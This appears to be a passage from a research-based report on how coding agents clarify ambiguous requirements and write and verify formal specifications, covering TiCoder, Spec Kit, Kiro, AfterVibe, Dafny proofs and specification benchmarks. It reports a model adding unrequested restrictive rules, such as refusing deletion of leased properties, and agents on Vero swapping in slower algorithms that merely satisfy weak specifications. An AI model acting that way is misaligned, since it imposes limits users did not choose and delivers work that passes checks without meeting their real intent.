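Suppose there are ten candidates, and four of them keep repeated values. All ten pass the first test, so its score is 0 and the user's "yes" removes none of them. Four pass the second test and six fail, so its score is 0.67, and the user's "no" removes the four that passed. The user has settled whether to keep repeated values without having to think of the question or read any code.

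The "no" rules out [2, 2] but doesn't show that the correct output is [2]. Another version of TiCoder therefore asks the user to type the correct output and discards every candidate that returns anything else.

Fakhoury and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary assistant. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one with each assistant. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. The ordinary assistant showed all five at once. With the other two, the programmer first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that conflicted with the answers, which usually left three or four.

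Participants judged the programs correctly 40% of the time with the ordinary assistant, 84% with the version of TiCoder that asked yes-or-no questions, and 64% with the version that had them type the outputs. Only the yes-or-no version was significantly better than the ordinary assistant. Participants reported less mental effort with both versions, and the time they took didn't differ significantly. Having fewer programs to choose from can't explain the whole improvement, because a random pick would have been right 20% of the time with five programs and at most 33% with three.

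Typing the output was harder because people made mistakes on edge cases. In one task, the function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the correct output for [1, 2, 4, 6] was 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output typed 3, and one wrong answer is enough to discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it.

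The study was small, and it used short functions and wrong programs written by GPT-3.5. Nine of the 15 participants were in academia, although Lahiri describes the group as professional developers. The study is reasonable evidence that people judge a concrete example more easily than a page of code, and that probably still holds with better models. It is much weaker evidence about large programs, where even a single test can be hard to understand.

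### How many questions it takes

Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of behaviours still possible. So *q* answers can distinguish at most 2<sup>*q*</sup> behaviours, and identifying one of *n* requires

2<sup>*q*</sup> ≥ *n*, or equivalently *q* ≥ log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

Finding which of eight equally likely behaviours a person wants takes at least three yes-or-no questions, which narrow the candidates to four, then two, then one. Asking about one behaviour at a time takes 4.4 questions on average and can take seven, which is why TiCoder prefers tests that split the candidates evenly. Choosing among the 64 ways to remove duplicates from a list takes at least six questions.

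Fewer questions are enough if one behaviour is much more likely than the others. Suppose the usual behaviour is right for 93% of users and seven others are right for 1% each. A tool that asks about the usual behaviour first will finish after one question for 93% of users and needs about 1.2 questions on average.

A user who types the output can also settle several choices at once. For example, a tool could ask what removing duplicates from [3, 1, 1.0, 3, 5, 4] should give. The answer [3, 1, 5, 4] shows that the user wants one copy of each value, in the original order, with 1 and 1.0 treated as duplicates. It settles all three choices because each of their eight combinations gives a different output. But the user has to consider all three choices at once, and the study suggests that people often get such answers wrong, so it may be better to ask three easy questions instead.

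### Differences that no candidate shows

TiCoder can separate candidate programs only where their behavior differs. If they all return a task's ID as a number, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did, a test for a text ID scores 0, so TiCoder ranks it below any test that splits the candidates.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two collections of short Python problems, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one collection, GPT-4-turbo's programs were right 69.8% of the time without questions, 80.7% after one question and 83.1% after five. For 13.1% of the problems, none of the model's 100 candidate programs was right, so discarding candidates couldn't leave a correct one.

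Current models would write more correct candidates for such problems, but Lahiri acknowledges that writing many candidates for large programs takes a lot of resources. A tool that looks for undecided cases in the written requirements can use fewer, because it doesn't need two programs that behave differently.

### What written-specification tools produce

Many developers now have an agent help write a specification before it writes code, a practice called spec-driven development. Two of the best-known tools for it are GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro.

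According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, a Spec Kit project starts with a "constitution", a set of rules for the whole project, such as a requirement to check all user input. The agent then writes a specification of what the software should do and why, a plan that covers the technical design, and a list of tasks. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) recommends making each task small enough to build and test separately.

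In an optional step, the agent asks the user about anything underspecified and adds the answers to the specification. The guide's example is a task manager called Taskify. The request specifies that users can comment on tasks, but not who may edit or delete a comment, and the guide suggests comment permissions as one topic for questions. In later steps, the agent looks for conflicts between the documents and compares the finished code with those documents.

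Kiro also produces requirements, a design and a list of tasks. Each requirement begins with a "user story" (who wants something and why), followed by acceptance criteria in a fixed form, such as "WHEN a Property Owner confirms deletion, THE Platform SHALL remove the Property record".

Lahiri objects that Spec Kit's specifications remain informal and that a machine can't check them. A language model can compare prose with code, but ambiguous prose may match more than one program. For the rule "Notify customers and staff who have opted in", the model could approve either a program that emails every customer or one that emails only customers who opted in.

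Kiro can turn some requirements into tests that run on hundreds or thousands of random inputs. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* gives the example of an app for selling cars, where any car that any user adds to their favourites must appear in that user's list. Testing this rule on random inputs covers far more cases than a test with one user and one car. But according to Kiro's documentation, a test of this kind passes wrong behaviour if the rule is too weak. For example, a program that puts every car in everyone's favourites would pass this test.

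### Finding gaps in the requirements

Kiro can also analyse requirements before any code exists. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model translates each requirement into logic several times, and a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) groups the translations that mean the same thing. If the model translates "remove the record" sometimes as erasing it and sometimes as hiding it but keeping it for audits, Kiro asks the user which is right.

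Kiro measures the disagreement by its semantic entropy. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of translations with meaning *i*, the usual formula is

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*.

*H* is 0 if ten translations are all the same, about 0.9 if they split seven to three, and 3.3 if they are all different. When *H* is low, Kiro accepts the most common translation. When *H* is high, Kiro treats the translations as unreliable, and the requirement needs rewording. When *H* is in between and a few readings dominate, Kiro asks the user about the requirement. Like TiCoder, this method misses an ambiguity if the model translates the sentence the same way every time.

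The solver finds conflicts and gaps in the rules by reasoning about combinations of conditions, so nobody has to write a faulty program first to reveal them. In Kiro's example, five rules describe how a shop handles orders. One puts orders for out-of-stock items on backorder and another forbids backorders, so the solver reports a conflict. It also finds that no rule states what to do with an order that is neither newly submitted nor cancelled.

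But the solver only checks conditions that the model has included in the logic. If the requirements never mention gift cards, it is unlikely to find that gift-card refunds are undecided. It can also flag situations that can't occur, such as cancelling an order before anyone has submitted it. Kiro says its analysis most needs to improve at handling this kind of unwritten background knowledge.

### Stating what a requirement is for

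A user can help a model find missing cases by explaining the purpose of a requirement. Suppose the website owner had asked for a password-reset link "so that only the account's owner can get back in". Someone else who finds an old email with a working link could also get in, so a model has a reason to make the link stop working after one use, even if the website owner never thought of old emails.

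Kiro uses a requirement's stated purpose to find cases the requirement leaves out. In its example, a property owner wants to delete a property "so that I can remove properties I no longer manage". The model starts from a successful deletion and works backward to what could prevent it. This produces three cases that the requirement didn't mention: the property doesn't exist, it has active leases, or the owner cancels when asked to confirm. A solver working from the requirement's text alone would have had no reason to consider leases.

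The model also decides what should happen in these cases. One doubtful decision is a rule that the platform must refuse to delete a property with active leases. Someone who has just sold an apartment building no longer manages it, but the tenants probably still have leases, so the rule would stop the seller from deleting the property as the user story describes. In Kiro's account, the model adds such rules automatically, before the stages that produce questions. Unless the user reads the new rule and objects, the model's guess becomes a requirement.

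A stated purpose is most useful when it leaves only one reasonable answer. If the shop's owner explains that customers shouldn't use returns to keep a discount they no longer qualify for, then the refund for one of the two $60 items must be $40, not $50 or $60. But that purpose doesn't determine whether the refund should go to a gift card or a bank account, so the model should ask.

### Do written specifications help?

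Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who use or make spec-driven development tools, analysed Reddit discussions and examined 266 popular repositories. Most of the people they studied found agents more reliable with a specification, but couldn't separate this from model improvements over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as prompting the agent directly. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that its code was any better.

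Other evidence is also thin. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports that extra checks against the existing code raised quality, as judged by a language model, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale across 32 features built in five repositories. This result doesn't measure the benefit of having a specification. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit in three teams, but the pilot wasn't designed as a controlled experiment.

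Any benefit from writing documents before coding may come partly from the effort of deciding what to build. Some people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that reading an agent's draft showed them what they hadn't yet decided. If this is the main benefit, a good conversation before coding might help almost as much as the documents. Chen and colleagues found that asking questions before coding led to better programs, which fits this explanation, though their models also wrote requirements documents.

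A specification can help a user notice a bad default only if the user reads it. Agents wrote most of the drafts in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, and most tool users read them only in part or had other agents review them. Such drafts can be very long. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) reports that when she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. She found Spec Kit's documents so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed code.

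She also saw agents ignore what was in the documents. Spec Kit's research notes described existing classes, but the agent treated these descriptions as new requirements and wrote the classes again. The tools have changed since she tried them in September 2025, but the later interviews include similar complaints.

Code and specification can also stop matching after the work is finished. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires a user's session to end after 30 minutes and a program that ends it after 60. The agent may have made a mistake, or somebody may have changed the limit on purpose and forgotten to update the specification. An automatic check can find the mismatch, but a person has to decide which limit is right.

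### Recovering a specification from the conversation

Many people never write a specification and just talk to an agent until they like the result. Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) tested AfterVibe, a method for recovering a specification afterwards, on 72 coding sessions from inside a company.

A language model reads the conversation and the code that came out of it, then writes a description of the purpose, the main decisions and any facts that another agent couldn't find in the project's files. It adds a checklist of required behaviour. A second agent, which sees neither the conversation nor the finished code, tries to build the same change from this specification. The rebuilt code gets a score of

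3*f* + 2*v* + *a*,

where *f* is the share of the session's tests it passes and *v* is the share of separately written behaviour checks it satisfies. The last term, *a*, is 1 if a language model judges that the code as a whole does what the conversation asked for, and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is 6.

In one session, a developer rewrote a tool that deletes leftover records. The developer's summary left out the rule that the tool should skip a customer only if both of the customer's record lists are empty. An agent working from the summary wrote a program that stopped if either list was empty. That program failed both tests and satisfied 3 of 12 behaviour checks, for a score of 0.5. AfterVibe's specification included the rule, and the program built from it scored 6.

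Programs built from AfterVibe's specifications scored 5.06 on average, compared with 4.23 for those built from the developers' summaries. Length doesn't explain the whole difference, because the score was still 4.81 when Paltenghi and Chandra limited AfterVibe's specifications to about the length of the summaries. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because they wrote their summaries for reviewers who could see the code.

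Only 54.4% of the rebuilt programs passed all three kinds of check. The average rose to 5.74 after up to three rounds of revision, in which a model compared failed programs with the original code and rewrote the specification. This average is somewhat inflated because AfterVibe kept the best result from all rounds, so a lucky attempt counts as an improvement.

A high score shows that the specification describes the original program well, but not that the user wanted everything the program does. Paltenghi and Chandra treat behaviour that a developer accepted during the session as evidence of what the developer wanted. If the agent built a password-reset link that never expires and the owner didn't notice, AfterVibe could turn this into a requirement. The next agent to rebuild the program would follow that requirement and repeat the mistake.

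The method could still help find undecided cases. When a rebuilt program differs from the original, the specification has probably left something out, and the developer could say which behaviour is right. But the comparison has to include the original, because the agents often made the same wrong guess. This can be seen in the failed attempts at the same task, which were nearly as similar to each other as successful ones were (0.86 against 0.89, where 1 means identical).

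### Which decisions are worth a question

The rule that an agent should ask when *pL* > *c* assumes that the user answers correctly. Let *e* be the probability that the user gives a wrong answer. Without a question, the expected cost is *pL*, the chance of a wrong guess times the time needed to fix it. With a question it is *c* + *eL*, because the user spends time answering and may still be wrong. So the agent should ask only when

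(*p* − *e*)*L* > *c*.

If half of users would type the wrong output for [1, 2, 4, 6], asking them to type it is worthwhile only when the agent's own guess would be wrong more than half the time. Showing users two possible results and explaining how they differ may reduce their error rate enough to make the question worthwhile.

The refund rule is worth asking the owner about because sensible owners would choose different rules, they know their own policy, and a mistake would affect many customers before anyone noticed. The reset link is also important, but almost every owner would want it to work only once, so the agent should build it that way and tell the owner.

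Some questions can wait if the agent picks a default that is easy to reverse. If it isn't clear whether "delete" means erasing a record or hiding it, the agent can hide the record until the owner decides, since an erased record may be impossible to recover. This default works less well if a customer has a legal right to have the data erased.

Agarwal and colleagues asked tool users how they decided whether to write a specification. Most went by the size of the task. This saves effort on small jobs, but size is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong default would do. A refund rule may take one line of code, and one participant said that a small change "might be related to 10 other features". A few others went by risk, which is closer to the formula.

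Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* recommends its analysis for complex features, fields such as finance and healthcare, and requirements that nobody has reviewed. Users can dismiss a question if they left the wording ambiguous on purpose.

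## How does a formal specification fix behaviour, and what does it cost to write?

Once the shop's owner has decided how refunds should work, somebody has to record the decision in a form that later agents will follow. A formal specification does this without the ambiguity of prose, but people disagree about whether writing one takes less work than writing the program.

### From a request to a proof

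Suppose a user wants a function that returns the elements two arrays have in common. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, an agent starts by stating the precondition and the postcondition. This function needs no precondition, because it should work for any two arrays, including empty ones. Lahiri discusses a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for this task. Its main clause is

`forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

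In words, every value in the result must be in both arrays. Another clause forbids repeated values in the result. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong".

Next, the agent writes the code. A simple program starts with an empty result and goes through the first array from left to right. Whenever it reaches a value that is also in the second array and not yet in the result, it adds that value.

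The agent then has to help with the proof. The arrays can have any length, so the verifier can't follow the loop one pass at a time. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that the result has no repeats and contains only values from both arrays. This is true at the start because the result is empty. Each pass keeps it true because the program checks a value before adding it. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition.

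Finally, the agent runs the verifier, which turns these claims into logical formulas and uses a solver to check them. If the solver can't confirm them, the agent revises the code or the invariant and tries again.

The program above passes, but so does one that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no values, so it cannot violate a clause that applies only if a value is in the result. Lahiri reports that an automated check found this fault, which the experts had missed. Replacing `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("if and only if") fixes it by also requiring every shared value to be in the result. The table shows the effect for the arrays [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

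| Result | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2, 3] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [3, 2] | Accepted | Accepted |
| [1, 2, 3] | Rejected | Rejected |

The invariant has to change as well. After each iteration, the result must now contain every shared value the loop has reached so far. The correct program still passes, with a slightly longer proof.

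Even the corrected specification leaves the order of the result open.

### A design error found before the code existed

Trying to prove a property can reveal cases nobody had considered, sometimes before there is a program to test. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, describes how this happened with Monad's rules for transaction fees.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. On the Monad blockchain, the computers save time by agreeing on the order of transactions before working out the results. When they accept a transaction, they have only the sender's balance from three blocks (batches of transactions) earlier, and the sender may have spent the money since then. If a sender can't pay the fee when the transaction's turn comes, the whole network halts.

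The designers therefore reserved 10 MON, Monad's currency, in each account for fees. With some exceptions, the network undoes any transaction that would spend this reserve on something else. The rules were meant to guarantee "fee solvency", meaning that an account can cover the fee for each accepted transaction when its turn comes.

In 2025, while the design was still only a document, engineers began modelling it in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. Within a few weeks they found that the draft checked only the sender's balance. Suppose Alice has allowed a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, to act for her account. Bob sends a transaction that triggers the contract and moves all of Alice's money elsewhere. The check passes because it covers only Bob's balance. If the network has already accepted a transaction from Alice as the next one, she can't pay its fee. The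 corrected design checks every account whose balance has changed, except smart contract accounts.

The engineers didn't need to think of Bob's trick in advance, because fee solvency is a claim about every accepted transaction. Proving it requires showing that no earlier transaction could have emptied the account, and that step fails if the network checks only senders.

Category Labs admits that careful review or testing might also have found the error. But when it gave the old draft to Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, the model missed this error and found a different one in the rules for emptying an account.

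Proving fee solvency by hand took four person-weeks in July 2025. Category Labs thinks agents could now do more than 95% of that work. Its engineers write the specification first, ask an agent for a counterexample, fix the design and ask again. They request a proof only when the agent stops finding counterexamples. An agent may spend days trying to prove a false statement, but often finds a counterexample immediately when asked for one. A formal specification can therefore be useful even if nobody completes the proof.

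A later bug in Monad's code also supports this. The original proof covered only a model of the rules. The real program executes transactions in parallel using provisional balances, then checks the balances it relied on. The function that protected the reserve didn't record its assumptions correctly, and a computer on the test network crashed when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't find the bug from the code and the design document, but it did after the engineers gave it a formal specification of the function and explicitly asked for a counterexample. These are a few trials by a company that promotes the method, so they don't show how often it works.

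Fee solvency was also too weak to capture what users wanted. A network that accepted no transactions would satisfy it, just as an empty list satisfies the faulty specification for shared elements. An internal review found that Monad undid some transactions unnecessarily. Category Labs says it could have avoided this by proving a second property, that the network undoes a transaction only when a later one might otherwise be unable to pay its fee.

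### Languages for one kind of task

Most users can't read Rocq or Dafny. One response is to use a domain-specific language, which is easier to learn and to analyse.

*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 agents to translate Internet standards into 3D, a language for describing message layouts. The EverParse tool turns a 3D description into a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming messages, and guarantees that the parser accepts exactly the messages that fit the description.

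For example, messages in TCP, one of the Internet's basic protocols, can include options. Each option starts with a byte that gives its kind. Options of kinds 0 and 1 contain nothing else, while those of kind 2 also have a length byte and a two-byte number for the maximum segment size. The description in the 3D language takes about 20 lines and looks like a set of C type definitions.

The guarantee doesn't protect against a mistake in the description. Internet protocols normally put the more significant byte of a number first, so the bytes 05 and B4 (in hexadecimal) mean 1,460. If the description uses `UINT16` instead of `UINT16BE`, the verified parser reads the bytes in the opposite order and gets 46,085. The simplified example in the paper also accepts any value for the length byte, although the standard specifies 4.

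To catch such mistakes, 3DGen generates test messages from a description and compares the parser's decisions with those of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. When the decisions differ, the agents revise the description. This produced a passing description for 9 of 20 message formats. For the other 11, Fakhoury and colleagues found that Wireshark was accepting messages that broke the standard. After two of the researchers corrected the expected results by hand, 3DGen had at least one passing description for every format.

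Some of these corrections required judgment. The standard for RTP, which carries live audio and video, defines version 2 of the protocol but doesn't clearly require every message to have that version number. The agents required it although Wireshark didn't, and Fakhoury and colleagues accepted the agents' stricter reading.

Several descriptions of the same format could pass all the tests and still differ. For the protocol ARP, one of three passing descriptions wrongly allowed extra data at the end of a message, and no test caught this. Because 3D is such a limited language, a solver can search for a message that one description accepts and another rejects, or prove that none exists, whereas TiCoder can only compare programs on tests that a model has generated. The solver found differences in meaning for 7 of the 8 formats that had more than one passing description. A person could then look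 at an example message and decide which description was right.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system meant to help people who don't program. It checks programs in Ansible, a language for managing computers remotely, against specifications written in a restricted form of English that has an exact meaning.

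The instruction "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean making a second copy on the remote computer, or copying the file between the remote computer and the controlling computer, in either direction. Councilman and colleagues meant the first, but all six models they tried wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer, so comparing the six programs would not have revealed the ambiguity. A specification in Astrogator labels each path "remote" or "controller", and the user can see the choice before approving it.

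The language leaves out details that most users couldn't judge. A user can ask for "numpy", a popular Python library, and Astrogator looks up the name that the computer's operating system uses for it. The specification also leaves out other choices, such as whether a program that downloads code with the tool Git installs Git first or relies on it already being installed. Astrogator can identify such assumptions so the user can check them.

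On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. In this experiment, it accepted any program that satisfied the specification, even if the program made other assumptions. Councilman and colleagues left translating requests into specifications for later work, so their results don't show whether users would notice a wrong translation.

### Proofs are becoming cheap

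For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was writing the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C code. Proving them correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a day per line of code.

By September 2025, language models were fairly good at proofs about short programs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. Part of the difference may be that Dafny and Verus leave much of the logical work to a solver, while Lean needs a more explicit proof. Adding a description in ordinary English did not significantly change the success rates, which makes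 sense because the verifier checks the program only against the formal specification.

VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, consists of programming-contest problems, each with a formal specification and a correct program. GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models tested, proved 14% of the programs correct on the first attempt. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007 programs correct. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

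These results aren't directly comparable, because Opus worked in Lean instead of Verus and could revise its proofs after seeing errors. But the difference in language doesn't explain much of the improvement. When Serbanuta and colleagues reran the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with up to ten attempts at each, Opus solved 49. Opus may have seen some of the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these problems existed before.

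Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tests agents on writing and proving 43 projects with 2,705 formal specifications. One specification, for a bank, requires that if an account doesn't yet exist, creating it gives it a balance of zero. It doesn't cover what happens if the account already exists, so a project needs many specifications.

GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects in the 90 minutes allowed for each. Ten of the projects were not completed by any agent. The hardest proofs tended to require the agent to first discover and prove facts about many parts of a program. Newer models may do better. *SeVerus* (November 2026) cites a success rate of 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 849 proof tasks from real systems software, at an average cost of $13.65 each. In its own experiments, agents succeeded less often and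 cost more when they saw less of the surrounding proof.

Proofs that are easy to produce can also help find faults in specifications. Agents working on Vero could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that several contradicted each other, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. But such proofs can't show that a specification is too weak. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. The specifications didn't mention speed, so the simpler algorithms still met them.

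In all of these experiments, the agents received ready-made specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) points out that this takes expertise in programming, specification and proof, and says this is why benchmarks for verified programs remain small.

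### Is a specification shorter than the program?

*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and much harder to write than the application itself. If so, making proofs easy to produce only moves the work from writing the application to writing its specification.

Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a blog post by Gabriella Gonzalez, makes a similar argument about specifications in prose. OpenAI published a program called Symphony, which manages coding agents, together with a specification that other people's agents could use to build their own version. Gonzalez points out that much of the document is code in all but name. For instance, it gives the delay before a retry, in milliseconds, as

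10,000 × 2<sup>*attempt* − 1</sup>,

up to a limit of five minutes. The document was one-sixth as long as the program but still not precise enough. When Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. Even after Claude had fixed them, the program made no progress on a simple test task.

A single attempt from March 2026 is weak evidence about today's agents. But the retry formula is a good example of a requirement that can't be shortened much. If the user wants exactly those delays, the specification and the program both have to contain that formula.

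Gonzalez quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1978 note *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, which argued that instructing computers in ordinary language could make life harder for people as well as machines. The note doesn't support the case against formal specifications, because Dijkstra called formal symbols a privilege rather than a burden. He thought they rule out nonsense that is very hard to avoid in ordinary language, so he would probably have preferred a Dafny postcondition to Symphony's prose.

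Kleppmann is more optimistic, saying that writing a specification is far easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand. That is surely true of seL4, but the specification may still be no easier to write than the program.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a specification is easier to write than an *optimized* program. He suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification. An agent can then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. The slow program serves as a reference implementation, but a proof, rather than tests, shows that the fast version matches it.

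A specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, an article based partly on a conversation with de Moura, gives two examples of properties to specify for a payment system: money can't disappear during a transfer, and the system can't charge for the same transaction twice. An agent can recheck such properties whenever it changes the code.

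Sorting a list of numbers gives reason for optimism about formal specification. A complete specification has two clauses: in the result, no number is larger than the one after it, and every number occurs as often as it does in the input. A simple sorting program may take ten lines, and a fast one for general use can take hundreds. The same two clauses cover both, so an agent can keep improving the program without anyone revising the specification.

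But a short specification can still be wrong. *The Specification Spectrum* includes a property test for sorting that checks only whether the result is in order, not whether it contains the same elements as the input. Gerhart and Yelowitz found the same omission in published specifications fifty years earlier.

For some problems, the specification is easier to get right than the program. One VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer, returning 0 if the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. In the abridged version that Serbanuta and colleagues print, the specification is longer than the program and describes much the same calculation. But the program needs a special rule for −2,147,483,648, because the positive version of that number is too large for 32 bits. The specification uses integers of unlimited size, so it doesn't need one.

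The sceptics have a stronger case when a business rule has many exceptions. Suppose the shop normally refunds the difference between what the customer paid and what the remaining items would cost alone. It doesn't accept returns of clearance items, always accepts returns of faulty items, and gives store credit instead of money after 30 days. Each exception takes about as much space in a formal specification as in the program. Somebody also has to decide what happens when two exceptions apply, for example when a clearance item is faulty.

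De Moura's shortcut of using a simple program as the specification doesn't help with a refund calculation. The calculation doesn't need to be fast, so the simple program could also be the finished product.

A partial property can still be well worth writing. Let *P* be what the customer paid and *R* the refund. The owner might require that

0 ≤ *R* ≤ *P*.

The shop's normal refund rule violates this requirement, even though the requirement looks too obvious to be useful. Suppose a customer buys one item for $95 and another for $10. The order comes to $105, so the customer gets the $20 discount and pays $85. If the customer returns the $10 item, the other would cost $95 on its own, so the refund is 85 − 95 = −$10, and the customer would owe the shop $10.

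If a return takes an order below $100, the refund is the price of the returned item minus $20, so any item that costs less than $20 gives a negative refund. A verifier would fail to prove the property, and the solver could probably supply a counterexample like this one. The owner would then have to decide what to refund for items under $20, perhaps nothing.

The property doesn't determine the right refund, and a program that never refunds anything would satisfy it. But it takes one line to write, and it will also apply to any exceptions the owner adds later.

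The length of a specification doesn't show how much work went into it. Fakhoury and colleagues report that describing the network messages for a set of Microsoft products in 3D took about 5,000 lines and 18 months, partly because people had to find out what the formats really were. That work is part of deciding what the software should do, and a programmer who skipped the specification and wrote the parsers directly would still have needed most of the same information.

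AI can reduce the work of writing the decisions down. Kleppmann expects agents to help translate between ordinary and formal language, with some risk of losing subtleties. People would then need to read specifications more often than write them. Category Labs advises engineers to learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge whether a formal statement is the one they want. The shop's owner could judge 0 ≤ *R* ≤ *P* without training, but would probably need help with a formal version of the whole refund policy.

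## Do models write formal specifications that match the request?

An agent could write the shop's refund policy as a formal specification, but someone would still have to check whether it matches what the owner wants. The owner can't provide a complete statement of intent to check it against. Researchers who measure how well models write specifications have the same problem. They use four main methods, each of which misses some kinds of fault.

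### Testing a specification without the full intent

One method is to test the specification on outputs already known to be right or wrong. A customer who paid $100 for two $60 items and returns one should get $40, so the refund specification must accept $40 and reject $60. A specification that only requires the refund to be between zero and the amount paid accepts both, so it fails. But this method can't catch errors in situations the tester forgot. If every customer in the tests pays by credit or debit card, a specification with the wrong rule for gift cards can still pass.

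Wrong outputs are harder to collect than right ones, so some researchers make them by altering right ones. They might change $40 to $39, $41 and $0, and check that the specification rejects all three. But small alterations may not resemble real mistakes. Suppose the shop charges $5, $10 or $20 for delivery, depending on the weight. A specification that requires only that the charge be one of these amounts rejects $9, $11 and $0 in place of $10, so it passes the test, but it lets the shop charge $20 to deliver the lightest parcel. An altered output can also be right. If the user wants the elements that two arrays share and doesn't care about their order, [3, 2] is as good as [2, 3], and a specification is right to accept both.

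Researchers can also alter the program instead of its output. According to *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), Endres and colleagues scored model-written postconditions in 2024 by checking whether the correct program satisfied each postcondition and how many buggy versions the postcondition rejected.

Researchers can also compare the specification with an expert's version. If a proof shows that the two are equivalent, they agree on every input, which tests can rarely establish. But the expert may have made a mistake. According to Amster and colleagues, Bursuc and colleagues read the specifications in their own benchmark and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were bad translations of the task. A request may also have several reasonable readings, and the comparison penalizes a model for using a different one from the expert.

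Finally, researchers can ask a language model whether the specification matches the request. This takes little effort and needs neither test cases nor an expert, but the judging model may miss the same detail as the model that wrote the specification, or reject a specification that does match.

Even the first method is difficult, because many formal specifications can't run like ordinary code. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models prove in Rocq that a specification accepts each right output. Each problem had about 756 right outputs on average. Depending on the model, between 1% and 28% of the specifications passed both this test and a second one with wrong outputs. But even when experts had written the specifications, the best model could prove that they accepted all the right outputs for only 30% of the problems.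 The low scores therefore reflect difficult proofs as well as bad specifications.

### Contest problems and hostile inputs

Agarwal and colleagues avoided many of these proofs in their May 2026 benchmark, Verus-SpecGym. They extended a Verus feature that turns specifications into ordinary code, so when the verifier couldn't settle a case, they could run the specification on it. The benchmark has 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent reads each problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition, as in the leftmost-search example, though the problems are much harder.

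Most of the cases that a specification should reject come from contestants trying to break each other's programs. After a program passes the official tests, another contestant may "hack" it by submitting an input that they expect it to get wrong. If the site rules the input invalid, the precondition should reject it. If the input is valid and the program answers wrongly, the postcondition should reject that answer. These are real mistakes, made in programs that had already passed tests, so they probably expose weak specifications better than arbitrary alterations do.

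Problems have about 234 cases on average. The agent sees three of them, all of which its specification should accept, and has 75 minutes and $2.50 to spend. The table's middle column shows how often a specification was right on every case. The last column shows how often it was right on every case it should accept.

| Model | Right on every case | Right on cases it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
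| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 21.5% | 24.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score drops 19 points between the two columns. In nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted everything it should but also something it shouldn't. For example, one specification in the study accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, even though the problem ruled them out.

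Inability to solve the problem doesn't explain most of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have only one right answer for each input and for which the model had written a faulty specification. When asked to write a Python program instead, the model solved 153 of them. The open models had more basic trouble, because many of their specifications didn't compile.

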